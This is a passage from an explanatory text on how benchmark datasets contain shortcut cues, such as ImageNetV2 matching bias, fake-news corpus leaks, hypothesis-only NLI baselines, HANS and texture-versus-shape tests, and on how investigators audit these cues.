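The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, more than the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet (from 2012) and a few models designed to match it.

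The first row of the table is puzzling because the original images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the matching had failed. About ten workers had judged each picture, which gives only a rough estimate of its true selection frequency. The original images had already passed a quality check, whereas the Flickr pool contained many poor candidates. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an original image.

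Engstrom and colleagues explain this with coins. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins, and somebody flips every coin ten times. About one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads all ten times and match the rigged coins on this test, but it will land heads only half the time from then on.

They also worked out the size of the effect in a simplified model. Let the true selection frequencies s follow the distribution p<sub>1</sub> in the original dataset and p<sub>flickr</sub> in the pool, and let n workers judge each candidate. If p<sub>1</sub> is a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution and p<sub>flickr</sub> a Beta(α, β) distribution (a common family for quantities between 0 and 1), the frequencies in the rebuilt set follow

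$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{flickr}}(s).$$

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, about 29% of the rebuilt set is distributed like the unfiltered pool. The share falls to 9% with forty workers and keeps approaching zero as more are added, without ever reaching it.

The team then had forty workers judge each image. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the matched ones, so the new set was harder. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points. The raw data from the 2019 experiment also support the explanation, since using five workers per image instead of ten, which makes the estimates noisier, widened the gap from 12 to 14 points.

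The correction also weakens an argument in the earlier paper. The slope of the line falls to 1.01 (±0.09), so it is no longer clear that later models gained more on the new images than on the old.

Pictures that workers select less often are harder for the models, but nobody has established which features make them harder, so these results don't prove that ImageNet models use shortcuts. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as candidates. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old, so the difficulty may be specific to the models. The two studies do show how much a minor step in making a dataset can affect a score. Recht and colleagues carefully followed good documentation but still ended up with a noticeably different distribution.

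### Telling where an image came from

An easier way to look for traces of a dataset's origin is to train a classifier to name the source of each image, as Torralba and Efros did in 2011. In Liu and He's version of this task, a network identified the source of 84.7% of the images. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged only 45.4%, which is closer to chance than to the network's accuracy, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. An investigator who only looks through the pictures is therefore likely to miss most of the useful cues.

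Liu and He tested whether the network relied on technical traces, such as those left by image compression, or on what the pictures showed. They degraded all the images in several ways and trained new networks on each version. Accuracy was still 75.1% with strong noise, 78.1% with heavy blur, and 68.4% when they shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. They inferred that technical traces were not the main factor. The features a network learned by identifying which dataset a picture came from also helped somewhat with recognising objects. A simple classifier built on these features got 27.7% of ImageNet pictures right, compared with 6.7% for one built on a network with random parameters.

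*What Are We Really Measuring?* disputes this reading. The original pictures tend to differ in size between the three collections, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. To test whether networks use these patterns, the researchers generated artificial textures that show no objects. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, three trained networks assigned between 746 and 831 out of 1,000 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, which is typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. When the researchers partly removed the patterns by shrinking all the photographs to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging them again, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

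These experiments provide strong evidence that the networks use image size as a cue. The paper also argues that the three datasets barely differ in content. When the researchers grouped the pictures by features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. But such grouping picks up only the broadest differences between pictures. A simple classifier trained on the same features named the correct source 66.9% of the time, although traces of image size may account for part of that. Cues from both image size and content are probably present, so the investigator should ask about file sizes and resizing as well as subject matter.

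In medicine, similar traces could affect a diagnosis. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) repeated the test with large public collections of chest X-rays, and modern networks again identified the source with high accuracy. They relied mainly on pixel intensity and texture, and shapes made little difference. If a dataset took most of its pneumonia cases from one collection and most of its healthy patients from another, a network could score well by identifying the collection, without detecting signs of pneumonia. The paper does not settle whether existing disease classifiers do this.

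### Datasheets and checklists

Investigators would have less to reconstruct if makers recorded how they built a dataset from the start. Makers can use two well-known templates, *Datasheets for Datasets* and *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, to report how they collected the labels, who the annotators were and how they controlled quality. *Benchmark Blindspots* (Despan, 2025) used a more detailed checklist of 27 items to audit datasets that appear in highly cited papers from TPAMI, a leading journal in computer vision and machine learning. Some items concern the annotators, including their number, training, pay and agreement with each other. Others cover where the data came from, why the makers chose that population, and whether they settled on the labelling scheme in advance.

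About 37% of the information was missing. Nearly all entries gave the source of the items, but 68.8% did not give the total number of annotators, 62.5% did not describe their training, and 76.6% did not explain why those annotators were chosen. Datasets from more frequently cited papers were no better documented. A few datasets, such as the street-scene collection Cityscapes, met at least three quarters of the requirements, which shows that thorough documentation is possible.

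These figures are only a rough guide, because Despan's audit is a bachelor's thesis in which only one person coded each of the 52 different datasets, and some of the counts contradict each other. The broad pattern is still plausible, and it matters for anyone looking for cues. Dataset makers best document what they can state in a line, while the missing information concerns how people arrived at the labels.

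### Construct validity

Even a complete datasheet doesn't show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists who design tests use the term construct validity for the extent to which a test measures the concept, or construct, its users intend it to measure. A benchmark for recognising cows has construct validity to the extent that a high score requires recognising cows. If a model can score equally well by finding grass, the benchmark measures something else, however many pictures it contains.

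The problem is greater for concepts such as reasoning or safety, which people define in different ways. Anyone who builds a reasoning benchmark has to define reasoning, choose tasks that represent it, and check that a model cannot solve them without reasoning, for example by remembering the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists construct validity as one of five factors that determine what conclusions a language model's score supports. The others are how close the top scores are to each other, whether test items were in the training data, how much the wording of the prompt affects the score, and how reliable the judge is if another model grades the answers.

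Reviews suggest that many benchmark papers omit basic checks. In 2025, Bean and colleagues examined 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, only 16% of these articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without either, readers cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

The calculation is often simple. Yadav and Bottou describe one for two classifiers tested on the same items. Let n<sub>12</sub> be the number of items that only the first classifier gets wrong and n<sub>21</sub> the number that only the second gets wrong. The first is worse, with 95% confidence, if

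$$n_{12} - n_{21} \;\ge\; 1.7\,\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}.$$

If the second classifier alone gets 40 items right and the first alone gets 10, the difference is 30 and the threshold is about 12, so the second is clearly better on that kind of data. The test can detect small differences because it ignores items that both get right or both get wrong. It cannot establish construct validity, since the second classifier might score higher only because it is better at finding grass.

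### Cues the makers did not notice

Documentation can record only what a dataset's makers know, and better forms cannot change that. The 1994 description of MNIST correctly states that the makers centred each digit by its centre of gravity, but it doesn't mention the half-pixel error, which nobody reported until 2019. Similarly, Recht and colleagues described their matching procedure in full, but the description did not reveal that noise would distort the result. Picture sizes in a web collection are easy to look up, but an investigator will check them only if she suspects that they matter.

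The investigator can therefore use the records to add a cue to her list, but not to show that the list is complete. Raw material is often more useful to her than a summary, since it lets her ask questions the makers never considered. Yadav and Bottou could trace each MNIST digit to its writer because NIST had kept the writers' identifiers along with the scans. Engstrom and colleagues could check their explanation against the 2019 experiment because the individual workers' judgements were still available.

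## Testing whether a dataset can be solved without doing the task

An investigator can measure how much the cues in a dataset help a model's score without listing them first. She trains a model that cannot do the task, because it lacks a necessary part of the input or is too simple, and checks its score. The model learns the cues during training. If it scores well, a larger model could score well in the same way.

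### Seven checks

The checks in the table need little computation. The first two compare a model's score with the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label.

| Check | What to run | Suspicious result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Train a model on fields such as date or category, without the content | A score well above the majority baseline | The way somebody collected the items gives away the labels |
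| Partial input | Train a model on part of the content, too little for the intended rule | A score well above the majority baseline | That part alone contains cues to the label |
| Very simple model | Train a linear model, for example on word counts | A score close to that of the best deep networks | A high score does not require the abilities that the deep networks add |
| Small training sample | Train the simple model on 1% or 2% of the data | A score close to the one with all the data | The cues are common and easy to learn |
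| Duplicates | Count the test items that also occur in the training set | More than a handful | Part of the score may come from memory |
| Deleting the strongest cues | Remove the features with the largest weights and train again | A collapse, or hardly any change | After a collapse, a few features carried the score; with hardly any change, the cues are too widespread to filter out |
| Split by source or topic | Train on some sources or topics and test on others | A much lower score than with a random split | The decision rule depends on something specific to the training sources or topics |

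The model in the second row is a partial-input baseline, as were the classifiers that identified objects from a blank patch of background.

Whether a high score is suspicious depends on how hard the task should be. Counting words is a sensible way to separate recipes from football reports, but it shouldn't be enough to tell whether a news story is true. The small-sample check works best with an untrained model, because a language model that has already read huge amounts of text may need only a few examples of a task it can largely do. Running the whole procedure once with shuffled labels is also worthwhile, because a score that stays above chance means the investigator's own code contains a mistake.

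### An audit of a fake-news corpus

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, ran checks of this kind on the ISOT corpus, which the data-sharing site Kaggle distributes as "Fake and Real News". The audit is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its code is public. The corpus combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Published models routinely score above 98% on it. This is surprising because checking a claim usually takes evidence from outside the article.

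Verma mainly reports the F1 score, which combines two quantities. If a model flags articles as fake, its precision P is the share of flagged articles that really are fake, and its recall R is the share of fake articles that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where TP is the number of fake articles the model flags, FP the number of real articles it flags by mistake, and FN the number of fake articles it misses. The best of four linear models had 3,536 true positives, 24 false positives and 44 misses on a random split, so its F1 was 7,072/7,140, or 0.9905.

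#### Three leaks

The subject field alone determines the label. All Reuters articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and the other articles have six other subjects. A model given only this field reached an F1 of 1.000.

The second leak is in the text, where the agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The third is duplication, since 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.37%) in a simple random split also occurred word for word in the training set. Verma searched only for exact copies, so the true overlap may be larger.

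A logistic regression, a standard linear model, reached an F1 of 0.9935 on titles and article texts that still contained the last two leaks, the duplicates and the agency's name. Removing only the duplicates lowered F1 to 0.9865, and removing only the agency's name lowered it to 0.9886. With all three leaks removed, F1 was still 0.9814.

Verma writes that roughly a fifth of the original test score reflected memorised text. The small drop suggests that the model would have classified most of the duplicates correctly anyway. If a share d of the test items are duplicates and a model remembers all of them, an accuracy of a on new items becomes

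$$d + (1-d)\,a.$$

For d = 0.194, duplicates raise an accuracy of 98% only to 98.4%, but raise 70% to 75.8%. They therefore distort scores on hard benchmarks much more than on easy ones.

#### Cues throughout the text

The logistic regression needed very little data. It reached an F1 of 0.870 with 271 training articles and 0.933 with 543 (2% of the training set). Given only the titles of all the training articles, it reached 0.927.

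Deleting the corpus's strongest cues didn't help much either. Verma ranked single words by their weight in the model, removed the top ones from the vocabulary and retrained it. F1 was 0.960 without the top 100 words and 0.926 without the top 1,000. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real articles, while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" pointed to fake ones. These words reflect the habits of a news agency and of web publishers, which run through the whole text. Verma concludes that filtering out words can't clean the corpus.

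#### Splitting by date and by topic

Verma then replaced the random split with two others. The first put older articles in the training set and newer ones in the test set. The second put Reuters' political news and three of the fake-news subjects in the training set, and Reuters' world news and the other three fake-news subjects in the test set.

Both splits also changed the share of fake articles in the test set, which makes F1 hard to compare. Average precision avoids the choice of a threshold for flagging an article. It uses the model's ranking of all test articles, from most to least suspicious:

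$$AP = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{article } k \text{ is fake}} P_k,$$

where m is the number of fake articles and P<sub>k</sub> is the share of fake articles among the first k in the ranking. For a ranking of three articles in the order fake, real, fake, AP is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The table gives results for the best linear model and for DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters that Verma trained further on the same articles.

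| Split | Fake articles in the test set | Linear model, F1 | Linear model, F1 with 46.1% fake | Linear model, AP | DistilBERT, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.1% | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| By date | 11.3% | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.9964 | 0.9999 |
| By topic | 11.9% | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |

The split by date revealed almost nothing, probably because the publishers' styles hardly changed during the period. The split by topic lowered the linear model's F1 by 18 points, but it also lowered the share of fake articles in the test set. To separate the two effects, Verma randomly discarded real test articles until 46.1% of the rest were fake, as in the random split. F1 recovered to 0.943. Verma therefore attributes most of the 18-point drop to the lower share of fake articles and a threshold that no longer suited it, and counts the 5.2-point drop in average precision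 as the genuine loss.

The role of the proportions follows from a formula. If a share π of the test articles are fake, and the model flags a share r of the fake articles and a share q of the real ones, its precision is

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}.$$

Verma's figures imply that q, the share of real articles wrongly flagged as fake, rose from about 0.6% in the random split to 5.5% in the split by topic. At this higher rate, precision is still about 94% if 46.1% of the articles are fake, but it falls to 70% if only 11.9% are fake, because there are then far more real articles to flag by mistake.

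But the changed proportions alone would have lowered F1 only slightly. With the error rates of the random split and 11.9% fake articles, F1 would be about 0.973. The split by date had nearly the same proportions, and its F1 was 0.977. Most of the 18-point drop came from the combination of more false alarms and fewer fake articles, so attributing it mainly to the proportions is misleading. Verma also treats average precision as unaffected by the proportions. That is not quite right, since a random ranking scores about π, the share of fake articles. The high average precision on the split by date suggests that this effect is small here and that most of the 5.2-point drop is a real loss.

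Even the split by topic is a weak test of whether the model depends on the publisher, because Reuters wrote the real articles on both sides of the split. A split by publisher would be stricter, but the corpus has no real articles from any other publisher.

#### A larger model and another dataset

DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993, but in one run its average precision fell by 12.9 points on the split by topic. Over five seeds, its mean average precision was 0.861, with a standard deviation of 0.057, and even the best run scored below the linear model. At its usual threshold, the model from the first run flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. Its F1 on held-out articles from the training topics was 0.9995, so a developer who relied on those articles would not have seen the problem.

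Verma infers that a more capable model exploits the shortcut more efficiently. This may be true, but DistilBERT also saw punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed from the linear models' input. Verma argues that the richer input favours DistilBERT and so cannot explain its larger loss. But punctuation habits can also identify a publisher, so the richer input may have given DistilBERT additional shortcuts.

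Finally, Verma trained the models on the whole corpus and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Two linear models and DistilBERT ranked a randomly chosen false statement above a randomly chosen true one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None was as accurate as always answering "real", which is right for 56% of the statements. The statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, so this difference may explain part of the failure.

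These results give no evidence that the models learned anything about truth, and the corpus didn't require them to. No publisher in it has both true and false articles, so a rule about publishers fits the corpus as well as a rule about truth. The counting argument describes the same situation, in which two cues always agree.

### Judging a sentence without its partner

The best-known partial-input baselines come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction), or may or may not be true (neutral). The answer is meant to depend on both sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than the majority baseline.

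In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with a majority baseline of 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it was right 53.9% and 52.3% of the time, compared with a majority baseline of about 35%.

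The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the sentences. They saw the caption of a photograph and had to invent one hypothesis of each kind. For a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a cue to contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs. Neutral hypotheses often added a purpose or a reason and tended to be longer. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became strong cues.

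Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their neural network beat the majority baseline on six of them. It reached 69.0% on SNLI, and on a dataset called SPR its 86.6% exceeded the best published result for models that saw both sentences, 80.6%. To look for words that give the answer away, they calculated

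$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)},$$

the share of hypotheses containing the word w that have the label l. A value close to 1 means that the word nearly settles the label.

A hypothesis-only model's success doesn't always reveal a flaw in the dataset. Poliak and colleagues allow that such a model might judge a hypothesis by world knowledge, which is at least part of understanding language. Success based on annotators' habits is harder to excuse, and replacing the annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on sentences that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, so the language models' sentences may share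 patterns of their own. New models can still learn the cues in SNLI itself. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the top cues to contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

### Answering without the question

The corresponding test for multiple-choice benchmarks is to show a model the answer choices without the question. Current language models often do well at this, but Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that they can do so in two ways. Suppose the choices are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may pick the soda can because it is the only choice connected with drinks. Or it may infer from the other items, which are hard to recycle, that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. The paper counts only the first method as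 a shortcut.

To tell the two apart, they gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet the answer choices, without the questions, from up to 1,000 items in each of 12 benchmarks, and asked them to choose an answer and guess the question. If the majority answer was right but the guessed question did not match the real one, the researchers counted the item as having a shortcut. GPT-5 also judged whether the questions matched, and its verdicts agreed with human ones in 82% of 271 test cases.

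The correction made a large difference for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models solved 83% of its items without the question, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut after the correction. The share with a shortcut was 31% in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, and 12% in MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

The low figure for TruthfulQA may be too generous. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of its items on the web. A model that had seen an item in training could recognise the choices and recall the question, and the method would count the match as harmless inference from the choices.

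### Simple detectors for computer logs

Researchers can use a very simple model to show that a benchmark doesn't require the skill that complex models are built to provide. For example, computer systems record their activity in logs, and researchers train networks to find sequences of log events that indicate a failure. DeepLog and LogAnomaly, two well-known deep learning systems for this task, reported F1 scores above 0.9 on the standard datasets HDFS and BGL, according to *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022). Such systems learn which events normally follow one another, but a high score alone doesn't show that they recognise an unusual order.

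Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, examined six public datasets and found that most anomalies had little to do with the order of events. Their code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes a detector that ignores order. It counts how often each type of event occurs in a sequence and flags the sequence if its counts are too far from those of normal training examples. With about 1% of the normal HDFS sequences for training, it reached an F1 of 0.956, or 0.958 when it gave different weights to common and rare events. Two detectors that used order, by checking runs of two or three events, reached 0.854 and 0.877.

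On BGL, which comes from a supercomputer, an even simpler rule flagged any event of a type that had not occurred in the training sample. It caught 348,532 of 348,698 anomalous events and reached an F1 of 0.993. The same rule reached an F1 of only 0.527 on HDFS, so an investigator should try more than one simple detector before deciding that a dataset is hard.

The published results for the deep systems come from different data splits than those for the simple detectors, so a difference of a few points between them means little. Data preparation can also raise a network's score. *Towards Detecting Anomalies in Log-Event Sequences with Deep Learning* reports that the common practice of padding short sequences to a standard length artificially improves detection. The deep systems may still help engineers find failures, but their scores on these datasets are poor evidence that they have learned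 the order of events.

### A cue can be sufficient without being used

The audits measure how well cues could predict a dataset's labels, but they don't show which cues a particular model uses. In the ISOT corpus, the subject field is enough for a perfect score, but a model trained only on the text doesn't receive that field as input. Even when a cue is in the input, a model may rely on other cues that work equally well.

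Gururangan and colleagues tested how much natural language inference models that see both the premise and the hypothesis rely on the hypothesis. They called a test item Easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and Hard if it did not, then tested three leading models. The best, DIIN, was right on 93.4% of the Easy items in SNLI and 72.7% of the Hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

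The gap fits that conclusion, but it could have other causes. A model that always gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would get every Hard item wrong. DIIN got most of them right, so it must have used something else as well. The Easy items may also be easier for a model that does compare the two sentences. For example, when the hypothesis replaces "dog" with "animal", the entailment is straightforward, and the word "animal" is also a clue to the label.

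Balepur and colleagues found that removing the items with shortcuts from their benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten language models. Overall, the models also averaged about 77% accuracy both on items with shortcuts and on those without. Apparently the models didn't gain much from these shortcuts when they could read the question. To establish that a model uses a cue, an investigator has to change the cue and see whether the model's answers change.

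### What a clean audit leaves open

A dataset can pass a check and still contain a cue that the check cannot detect. On SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs, Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model and the majority baseline both scored 56.87%. But Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that simple features, including the number of words the two sentences share, predict SICK's labels well. A model given only one sentence cannot measure this overlap. The HANS test set, described in the next section, targets the same kind of cue.

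The baseline may also be too weak to find a cue that a person would easily notice. In DPR, another of the ten datasets, the hypothesis repeats the premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun. One hypothesis reads "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", and a person can tell without the premise that something is wrong with it. The hypothesis-only network was right 49.95% of the time, no better than chance. A stronger model might have done better, so this 2018 result does not show that 2026 models would also do no better than chance.

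Each split also tests only the property it makes different between the training and test data. On the ISOT corpus, a split by date gave an F1 of 0.977, so anyone who used only that split would have seen little cause for concern.

The investigator also needs to repeat the audit after any repair to the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the Easy items from SNLI could create new cues. For example, if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead. GoldenSwag, a revised version of HellaSwag, has fewer items with several correct answers, but Balepur and colleagues found shortcuts in 34% of its items, compared with 31% in HellaSwag.

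## Changing the test examples to tell rules apart

Before changing a cue, an investigator lists the rules the model might be using, such as "follow the shape" and "follow the grass", and works out which answer each rule would lead to on various inputs. She then makes separating examples, which are inputs where the rules lead to different answers. The trained model stays the same throughout.

### Four kinds of edit

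A small edit can change the correct label. For example, replacing the cow in a photograph with a horse changes the label from "cow" to "horse", even if the pasture stays the same. Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call an original item and its edited versions a contrast set. Experts made such edits by hand for ten language datasets, and models did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals. A useful measure is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. If each set has two items with different labels and a model always gives both items the same answer, its accuracy can still be 50%, but its consistency is zero.

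A wrong answer on an edited item shows that the model failed to respond correctly to the change, but not what it responded to instead. The investigator also has to choose the intended rule before she can say which edits change the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that someone might want to classify birds by habitat, in which case the background is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is spurious.

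Other edits, such as moving the cow from a pasture to a beach, should not change the label. If the model's answer changes, the model depends on something that the edit altered. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, edited text in this way by adding an irrelevant sentence, removing capitals and punctuation, or introducing typing errors while keeping words such as "not" intact. With typing errors in 20% of the longer content words, the smallest model changed its answer on 17% of sentence pairs, and three larger models changed theirs on 5% to 8%. But a model that always answers "cow" passes every such test, so the investigator also needs edits that change the label.

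An evaluator can also make two cues point to different labels, as in a picture of a horse on a pasture when the model associates pastures with another animal. The model's answer shows which cue it follows when the two conflict, but not how much it uses the other cue when both agree, as they do in most ordinary photographs.

Finally, she can remove one cue at a time. If accuracy falls, the model needed something she removed, but if it doesn't, the model may still use the cue. A model that answers "cow" when it finds either the shape or the grass will still recognise a cow on a pasture after she removes one of them. She has to remove both to see that the model was using them.

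### Reading a HANS score

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed the HANS test set to check whether natural language inference models judge a sentence pair by the words the two sentences share. They suspected three related shortcuts, in which a model assumes that a premise entails any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap), any unbroken run of its words (subsequence), or any complete phrase or clause within it (constituent).

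The premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" contains every word of the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists" but does not entail it. Such pairs are rare in ordinary data. *SesameBERT* (2019) notes that MultiNLI probably has too few counterexamples to stop a model from learning to predict entailment from word overlap.

HANS combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment". Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so a model that relies only on overlap always answers "entailment". The table shows what several simple rules would score if the two labels were equally common.

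| Decision rule | Shortcut gives the right answer (entailment) | Shortcut gives the wrong answer (non-entailment) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Word overlap only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "non-entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Overlap on 60% of items, intended rule on the rest | 100% | 40% | 70% |

Three of these rules have the same average, although only one of them relies on overlap. The average also depends on the mix of items. If the shortcut gives the right answer on a share w of them, overall accuracy is

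$$A = w\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{wrong}},$$

where a<sub>right</sub> and a<sub>wrong</sub> are the model's accuracies on items where the shortcut is right and wrong. On a test set where w is 0.95, the overlap rule scores 95%. The same rule scores 50% on HANS, and the investigator can see why only by reading the two accuracies separately.

In 2019, models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models had adopted the shortcuts.

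Delaunay's 2026 preprint uses HANS to test five newer models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. On 300 HANS items, half of them entailments, the smallest model was right 66.3% of the time, making 101 errors. If all the errors had been on non-entailment items, accuracy would have been 100% on entailments and about 33% on non-entailments. Delaunay reports that the errors were concentrated on non-entailment items built for the subsequence and constituent shortcuts, so accuracy was probably lower on non-entailments. The model gave its chosen answers an average probability of 87.6%, so its confidence was little help in spotting the errors.

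The four larger models scored between 89.3% and 94.0% on HANS. One of them, with 9 billion parameters, was only two points better than the smallest model on ordinary SNLI pairs (88.3% compared with 86.3%), but 26 points better on HANS. The results also show that current models do not necessarily share the failures found in 2019, although HANS has been public for years and the newer models may have seen it in training.

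The answer format can affect a model's score as much as the model's size does. Delaunay also tested Gemma4-8B, a general language model from Google, in two ways. It scored 81.0% on HANS when Delaunay read the answer from the probabilities of its first output token, and 54.0% when it had to write a structured record containing its answer. On the SNLI pairs, its score was higher with the second method, at 85.3% compared with 68.7% for the first. The second method used only 150 items per dataset, but the differences are too large for the small sample alone to explain. A low HANS score may therefore partly reflect the answer format.

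### Do image networks decide by texture or shape?

The best-known conflict experiment concerns image networks. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One result has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to assign each picture to one of 16 categories. The researchers counted how often the answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture, and calculated

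$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50. When the researchers trained the network on ImageNet images repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its shape bias rose to about 81%. The same type of network could therefore learn to prefer shape, and its preference depended heavily on the training data.

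But the formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one network's answers match the shape in 20 of 100 pictures and the texture in the other 80. A second network's answers match the shape in 2, the texture in 8, and neither in the other 90. Both networks have a shape bias of 20%, although the second recognises hardly anything in these pictures.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that these networks favour texture. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how performance changed, so no picture forced a choice between two objects. They found that the networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small-scale forms rather than the overall outline. Newer architectures and training methods substantially reduced this reliance. Medical networks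 depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

The two designs can disagree about the same network because they measure different things. For example, a hypothetical network might add up evidence for each category, giving local shape a weight of 3, texture 2 and the outline 1. It would recognise an object in an ordinary photograph if the total was more than 3.

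- Removing the texture from a photograph of a cat leaves 4, and removing the outline leaves 5, so the network still recognises the cat in both cases. Removing the local shape leaves 3, which is not enough. The removal test concludes that the network depends on local shape.
- Repainting the cat with elephant skin keeps the outline but may cover the eyes, the ears and the edges of the fur. "Cat" then has a weight of 1 and "elephant" a weight of 2. If the network has to choose, it picks "elephant", and the conflict test concludes that it prefers texture.

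Repainting may also carry some of the elephant's local shapes, such as deep folds in the skin, into the new picture, where the conflict test counts them as texture. Removing one cue can also change others. Blurring an image to suppress texture also blurs small edges, and cutting it into shuffled squares to destroy the outline adds new edges.

The 2019 experiment is good evidence that the networks it tested usually followed texture over outline in repainted pictures. It is much weaker evidence for the broader claim people often take from it, that these networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. Removing cues tests that claim more directly, provided that each edit affects only the cue it is meant to remove.

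### Controlling for length in fake news and sarcasm

In Ax-to-Grind, a corpus of about 10,000 Urdu news items, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa on this corpus, and it reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles. Haroon then tested it on Notri-Fact, another Urdu corpus, where both kinds of article average 160 to 170 words. The model labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, although about half were real.

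A model that treats long articles as fake would do this, and Haroon names length as the root cause. But the two corpora also differ in their sources and topics, and Notri-Fact joins each headline to the article's body. Any of these differences could have contributed to the failure.

Haroon also ran a more direct control by cutting all the Ax-to-Grind articles to at most 50 words and retraining the model. F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. This shows that a model can do well without the articles' full length, but it doesn't show whether the original model relied on length. The cap also leaves much of the length cue in place, since many real articles are shorter than 50 words and longer fake ones are cut to exactly 50.

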